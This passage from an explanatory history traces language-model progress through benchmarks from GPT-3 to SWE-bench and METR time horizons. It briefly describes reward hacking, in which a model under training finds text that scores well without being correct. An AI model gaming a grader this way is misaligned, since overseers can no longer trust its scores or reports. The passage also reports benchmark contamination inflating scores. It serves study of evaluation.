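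None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, partly because their input is split into tokens that each cover a large part of a word. To spell "objects" backwards, a model must have learned which letters each token contains. GPT-3 could still recover a word with stray punctuation between its letters about two thirds of the time.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored it on the questions with no detectable overlap with the training data. Most scores hardly changed, and they put an asterisk on the two sets of results that the overlap might have inflated.

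### What changed minds, and what the sceptics said

GPT-3 came from scaling up one training recipe. A single copy could translate, add and answer trivia questions, whereas BERT needed a separate copy for each task. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called it surprising that a model could, with few or no examples, do tasks it had not been trained for, and said this ability was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. Researchers at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such skills came just from adding parameters and data. Several expected larger models to gain more skills.

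It was less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples it was given. It might have picked up a new task from them, or they might only have signalled which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues thought this varied by task. They reasoned that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but probably had not learned to unscramble words then, since it could rarely do so without examples.

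*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that multiplying hardware and data was "not the path forward", noting that doubling the size of the leading model had improved LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 soon proved this wrong on that benchmark, gaining 8 points even without examples. But it was ten times larger than the previous leading model, which is consistent with the small return per doubling that the scaling laws predict. A LAMBADA score cannot settle the paper's broader argument, that text alone leaves out most of what people know about the physical world.

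Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, made a similar case against GPT-3 itself in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. They gave GPT-3 short everyday stories to finish. In one, a person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but did not understand what they refer to.

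Today's frontier models have little trouble with either story. That is weak evidence of understanding, because the article has been online since 2020 and later models may well have trained on it. Models still produce fluent, confident text that is wrong, the more general fault Marcus and Davis described, though they do so less often.

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, agreed with part of the criticism. They wrote that only scaling up text prediction would probably reach a limit, because the training gives every token equal weight and rewards prediction, whereas users want a system that pursues a goal. They suggested learning from human judgements, adding images, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

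## 2021 to 2023: code, mathematics and professional exams

In the three years after GPT-3, developers kept making their models larger, but many of the gains came from other changes. They chose training data more carefully, had models write out their reasoning, and used human ratings to make the answers more helpful. Scores on the tests HumanEval (programming), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) show how much these changes achieved.

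### HumanEval and training on code

GPT-3 could write a few very simple programs, although nobody had trained it for that. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They called the models Codex, and a version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

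Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, to test Codex. Each problem gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model completes the function, and software runs it against about eight checks. Researchers had often scored generated code with BLEU, which measures its resemblance to a reference solution, but they found that incorrect programs often scored higher than working ones.

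Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every check. To estimate it for one problem, they generated n programs, counted the c that worked, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of different sets of k programs that one can pick from n. Suppose that 2 of 10 programs work. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 56 contain no working program, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and averaged the results over all the problems.

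GPT-3 solved 0% of the programming problems in HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Extra attempts help most on hard problems. On one that involved unscrambling a string, Codex had a 0.5% chance of success with a single attempt, but a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

The 70.2% figure overstates what a user would get, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs works, and a user without a set of checks wouldn't know which one to keep. Chen and colleagues found that an improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one try and 77.5% when one working program out of a hundred was enough. When they kept only the program the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

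Training on code mattered far more than size. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from outside OpenAI, was trained on text that was 8% GitHub code and solved 11.4% of the problems. OpenAI's general models of similar size solved almost none. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters solved 13.2%. Chen and colleagues were also surprised to find that starting from a model already trained on ordinary text gave no better final result than training from scratch, though it made training faster.

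Scores on HumanEval then rose quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0% for a later version of Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 67.0% for GPT-4, both with a single try. GPT-4's score was more than double that of the original Codex 20 months earlier. The leading models passed 90% in 2024, so HumanEval no longer separates them.

### MATH and step-by-step working

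*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. A model has to produce the exact final answer, so guessing scores almost nothing. For comparison, six university students each tried 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

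The best model, a version of GPT-2 with additional training on mathematics exercises, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large but had not been trained on those exercises, scored 5.2%. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that progress would require new methods.

Fifteen months later, in June 2022, Google's Minerva reached 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made it by training PaLM, Google's general language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, using software that kept the formulas intact. These are the scores on MATH for the three sizes they trained:

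| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which was about 60 times its size. The last column comes from generating many solutions to each problem, 64 for the largest model, and keeping the most common final answer. This works because incorrect solutions tend to give different answers, while correct solutions all give the same one. Unlike pass@100, a majority vote doesn't require knowing the right answer. The scores are based only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets full credit.

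Minerva also wrote out its working before each answer. A Transformer does about the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, so a model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem with very little calculation. If it writes down intermediate results, they become part of its input and it can build on them. One MATH problem asks where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10). Minerva solved it in easy steps, writing that the slope is 4, then that y − 10 = 4(x − 5), then that y = 4x − 10, and finally that the answer is −10.

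Users can get this behaviour from a general model by putting a few worked solutions in its input. Wei, Wang and colleagues named this technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). It raised the largest PaLM's score on a set of primary-school word problems from 17.9% to 56.9% without changing the model's weights. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that writing out solutions made their models less accurate. OpenAI reported a MATH score of 94.8% for its model o1 in 2024, so that benchmark is now saturated too.

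### MMLU and the Chinchilla result

The slightly older MMLU benchmark, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Random guessing scores 25%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would average about 89.8%, though this figure is partly guesswork.

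GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, with 69% on American foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. It could recite the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic and then fail to apply it. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, raised the score to about 60% in December 2021. A much smaller DeepMind model scored higher in March 2022.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss with

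L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor that even a perfect model could not get below. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. Compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget any increase in N has to come out of D, and the best split is the one that makes the whole sum smallest.

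They found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model about 3.2 times larger and use about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times for the model and 1.8 times for the text. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for adjusting the weights in runs of every length. Developers usually shrink the adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, so the losses Kaplan and colleagues measured for shorter runs were too high. They also worked mostly with much smaller models.

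Laboratories had followed the earlier advice. The rule of thumb from the new results was about 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest models of the time were far below it:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
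| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Under this rule, GPT-3's training compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its MMLU score of 67.5% was more than seven points higher. A smaller model also costs less to run.

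Later researchers questioned the statistics behind the rule. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

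Some of the gain in 2022 came from correcting the mistake identified in Chinchilla rather than from steady scaling, and laboratories could get that gain only once. The correction also made text scarcer, because a hundredfold increase in compute now required ten times as much of it.

GPT-4 raised the MMLU score to 86.4% in March 2023. According to Kaliaperumal, o1 reached 91.8% in late 2024, above the estimated score for experts, and sites that track benchmarks now mark MMLU as saturated and leave it out of their rankings.

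### Human feedback and ChatGPT

A model trained only to predict text often handles a plain request badly. Given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions, because web pages contain such lists. Few-shot prompting avoids this problem, but most people do not want to write ten examples before making a request.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

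1. People write good responses to sample requests, and developers fine-tune the model on them.
2. People rank several of the model's responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict these rankings.
3. The first model practises on new requests, and reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that the second model scores highly.

People preferred the responses of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

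Training with human feedback made the models much easier to use but added little to what they knew. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training, and its average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Much of what surprised people about ChatGPT therefore probably came from pre-training, and had been available to programmers for some time. Someone who first tried a language model in December 2022 could easily have mistaken several years of progress for a sudden leap.

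### GPT-4 and the exams

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It did not disclose the model's size, training data or compute, so outsiders could no longer relate a leading model's scores directly to the resources behind it. It did publish results on a long list of exams written for people. The percentiles here compare the models with human test-takers:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
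| Uniform Bar Exam (American lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th | 163, about 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 154, about 63rd | 169, about 99th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10 (mathematics competition) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
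| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, on most exams that test knowledge and careful reading, but it hardly improved where each problem needs a new idea. On the AMC 10, it got 5 of 25 questions right, no better than guessing among five options. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

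The bar exam result drew the most attention, but its percentile turned out to be too high. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez showed that the 90th percentile matched figures from a February sitting in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score lower than the usual candidates. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile for a July sitting. He estimated that it ranked in the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time candidates, and in the 48th and 15th among those who passed. GPT-4's score of 298 is still a pass in every state that uses the exam.

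The other worry was that GPT-4 had seen the questions before. OpenAI took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and searched for them in the training data. It found no matches for the bar exam, but it did find matches for 39% of LSAT questions and 25% of HumanEval problems. Without the matching questions, GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 and its HumanEval score fell from 67.0% to 65.6%. Memorised questions therefore do not seem to explain these two results.

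However, OpenAI's search can miss a question that appears online in different words, and stronger evidence of memorisation came from outside the company. Horace He, a machine learning engineer, reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Memorisation probably inflated some programming scores more than OpenAI's check revealed, but it is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since both models had learned from large amounts of the same public web.

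### Whether abilities appear suddenly

On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce, and the largest scored 43.9%. GPT-3's arithmetic scores had jumped in the same way. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. If such jumps are common, the next model might gain a useful or dangerous skill without warning.

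Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, occurred under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came, the jumps became gradual improvement. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

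The effect is the same as with GPT-3's three-digit sums, but it is stronger when a task has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A rise from 50% to 80% per step is a large improvement in the model, but it barely raises the success rate in the right-hand column. The smaller rise from 80% to 95% lifts that rate from about 11% to 60%. Someone who sees only the final scores would conclude that the ability appeared between the 80% model and the 95% model.

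To test whether such a rise can be predicted, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval before the model had finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It measured the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives an improvement from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as one from 10% to 100%. The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems, where a jump would matter most, because a pass rate that is almost zero is very difficult to estimate.

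The main reply to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is that users care about whole tasks. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. For a person who needs all ten steps done, the change from 11% to 60% is real, whatever happened inside each step. Both sides can be right, because a model that improves steadily can become useful rather suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's result gives forecasters a better measure, success on each step, but forecasters have to know in advance which steps a task requires and be able to score each one.

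Errors also compound as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time, unless it can catch and fix its mistakes. To finish the hundred-step task 90% of the time, it needs 99.9% accuracy per step, and a test of short functions like HumanEval can hardly detect that difference.

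## 2024 and 2025: fears of a plateau, reasoning models and agents

In November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4 came out, journalists began to report that bigger models were disappointing the companies that built them. The first report was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it was not consistently better at programming.

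A Bloomberg story, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, reported similar problems at two more companies. It said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous version, but by less than its size and cost warranted. The same week, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. The Reuters article, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), also described delayed and failed training runs.

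Outsiders could check almost none of this, because the sources were anonymous, the models were unreleased and the scores were unpublished. Sutskever also had a commercial interest in the question, having just founded a company to pursue an alternative to scaled-up pre-training. Still, the accounts from three laboratories agreed, and their explanation was plausible. Good human-written text was running short, and the Chinchilla rule had increased the amount developers needed.

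A model could also follow the scaling law exactly and still disappoint anyone who expected another leap like GPT-4, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicted only about 11% less loss for each tenfold increase in compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" that week and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain.

Public test scores were equally ambiguous. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, scored about two points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, but that test was nearly saturated. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 0% to 5% in four years, which could have been stagnation or the bottom of an S-shaped curve. Scores on tests of repairing real software were climbing fast. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, the first of a new kind of model,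 two months before the reports appeared.

### Training on answers that software can check

A reasoning model has been trained by reinforcement learning to write out long, effective working before it answers. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its rewards came from a second model that imitated human preferences. On verifiable tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with tests to pass, ordinary software can check whether an attempt succeeded.

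OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek published its recipe for R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples from people. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The software gave the model a question and a template asking for working first and a final answer after it.
2. The model wrote 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or roughly 22,000 words.
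3. A fixed rule scored each attempt. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, and there was a separate reward for following the template. Nothing graded the reasoning itself.
4. The software compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group, to get its advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
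5. It adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, with limits on how far one round could move the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 follow the template. The mean reward for accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about accuracy from the group. The method therefore works on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

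DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer across several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The AIME is an exam for strong American high-school students, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is very unlikely to be right.

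The working also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, the model broke off its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again from the original equation. Such passages probably became common because attempts that included a check or a second approach reached the right answer more often, so training reinforced the pattern. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training, both accuracy and the length of the working jumped.

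DeepSeek did not use learned graders at this stage because a model under heavy training tends to find text that scores well without being correct, a fault known as reward hacking. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and further training on general requests. These steps made R1 a better product but barely improved its mathematics. R1 scored 79.8%, according to a press summary from Nature Asia, on the mathematics test where R1-Zero had scored 77.9%.

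It is less certain how much of its reasoning R1-Zero developed on its own, because it was built from a strong model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions press reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. It also quotes a researcher who thought almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

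### What o1 gained

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o. The last column gives the change in the odds of a right answer.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 28 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 8.8 |
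| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 1.4 |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When it appeared in late 2023, people with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% and the best model scored 39% (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). Diamond is a smaller selection of the same questions, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 became the first model to beat them. OpenAI cautioned that this shows only that o1 was better at some problems that someone with a doctorate would be expected to solve.

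The differences between subjects are more informative than the average. o1's extra reasoning helped enormously in physics, where questions often need a chain of calculations. A biology question may depend on a particular fact, which extra reasoning can't supply if the model doesn't know it.

OpenAI also found that o1 improved smoothly with more computation, both in training and when answering. OpenAI's charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies it by the same amount. With one answer per AIME problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems. Taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised the score to 12.5, and using a learned scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 raised it to 13.9.

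The value of extra attempts depended on having a way to choose among them. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with more programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. It would have scored 156 if it had submitted 50 of its candidate programs at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, because the contest's scoring could then identify the best programs.

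### o3 and the price of a puzzle

OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, about six weeks after the first plateau reports. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet designed in 2019 to test whether a system can handle problems unlike those it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Even o1 had scored only modestly, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*.

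Chollet's organisation ran the test on 100 puzzles that it had not made public. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called the outcome a "step-function increase" in AI capabilities:

| o3 preview setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

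Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. In its expensive setting, o3 produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle, and it used about 172 times as much computation as in the cheaper setting to roughly halve the errors. The o3 prices are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the expensive setting, then possibly $30,000. The figure in the table dates from December 2025 and uses the price of a later product.

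There were other reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. A combination of systems built for the contest could already score 81% on a separate private set at low cost. Chollet wrote that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not a general intelligence. He suggested that it succeeded by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, but said this was speculation.

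The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, and failed to return answers to most of the puzzles at high. OpenAI had not trained this model directly on the puzzles, had cut the computation available to it and had tuned it for chat, and nobody outside the company can tell which of these changes lowered the score most. Even so, a product on general sale had scored more than ten times as high as GPT-4o, while the December results had been achieved with little regard for cost.

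### From answers to actions

That autumn, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents would be the next thing to feel like a breakthrough. The software that runs an agent's loop is often called a scaffold or harness. It lists the available commands in the model's input and stops the loop when the model signals that the job is finished or a budget runs out.

Users once reported, for example, that the login code in Django, a toolkit for building websites, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. To fix this, an agent might search the project for the login function, open the file, add two lines that return early, and run the existing tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the agent's input, and the agent can respond to it with its next command.

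That feedback can make a model much more likely to finish a long task, because the model can use it to correct mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy per step also catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing a hundred-step task rises from 37% to about 90%. Training on verifiable tasks seems to encourage models to check their work and backtrack, which helps an agent more than a model answering a single question. Developers have since trained models directly for this kind of work. Kaliaperumal cites Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as examples.

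SWE-bench, introduced in October 2023, became the standard measure of progress. It uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken.

| Date | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
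| October 2023 | Claude 2, original SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Verified | 49.0% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Verified | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Verified | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Verified | 76.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Verified | 85.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Verified | 97.0% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. Claude 2 wrote its repair in a single attempt, using files selected by a search program, rather than working as an agent. The test also became fairer between the two results. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems, discarded those with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good repairs, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The scores from October 2024 onwards come from Kaliaperumal, who mixes developers' own figures with independent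 ones. He estimates that the odds of solving a problem grew about 5.8-fold a year.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, OpenAI no longer trusted SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to clean up. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%).

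Most of the faulty tests were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. Others were too broad, such as a test that covered three separate faults when the description mentioned only one. Because the engineers looked only at problems that were hard for o3, the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

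OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its ID alone. Margondai and colleagues cite separate evidence of memorisation. Given only a problem report, models named the faulty file far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for other projects.

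The audit makes the newest scores look odd. If about 82 of the 500 problems are close to impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge should score no more than about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which leaves only 15 problems unsolved, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps the auditors were too strict, or a strong model can guess a project's naming habits. The more worrying explanation is that the model remembered solutions from its training data, and OpenAI had found a case of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it mentioned a setting that the problem description did not require but that a later release of Django had introduced.

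This undermines the top of the curve much more than the rest. The odds of success grew about 3.4-fold between October 2024 and November 2025, then nearly tenfold in the next eight months, mostly in the range where the faulty problems matter. That later growth and the precise figure of 5.8-fold a year are therefore weak evidence. The rise from a few per cent to about 75% is more reliable. The repairs had always been public, so earlier models may also have seen many of them in training, and narrow tests lower scores as well as distorting them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This supports the direction of the trend, though OpenAI has since audited that test too.

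### Where the new method helped most

The gains from reasoning were very uneven. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures them by the extra training compute the older method would have needed for the same improvement. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI expects that some tasks gained almost nothing. In an OpenAI test, people comparing anonymous answers preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

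How quickly an answer can be checked also matters. Software repairs can be verified, but R1 did not improve much at them, probably because running a project's tests on millions of attempts takes far longer than comparing two numbers. The evidence is also biased, because benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers and could fail to show whether models have improved at judgement or writing good prose.

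Sutskever held the same view a year later. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and expected an age of research to follow. He may well have been right about pre-training, but the slowdown was limited to that method, and another was already raising scores in mathematics and code. A forecaster who took his November 2024 remark to mean that AI progress as a whole was stalling would have been wrong before the end of that year. The new method helped less with work that no program can grade, and the worry about a plateau was harder to dismiss there.

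## 2025 to 2026: measuring progress by the length of tasks

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after helping to create it, and any fixed set of problems is likely to be abandoned too. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed the time horizon as a measure that could be continued from one test to the next. METR's paper, by Kwa and colleagues, mainly used the 50% horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

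A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, not, as people often assume, the time a model can work without help. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that lists the group's estimates. By a long task, METR means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

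### How METR measures a time horizon

1. **Collect tasks.** Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks that software could score. Of these, 66 were single actions lasting 1 to 30 seconds, 97 came from a collection called HCAST and took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research.
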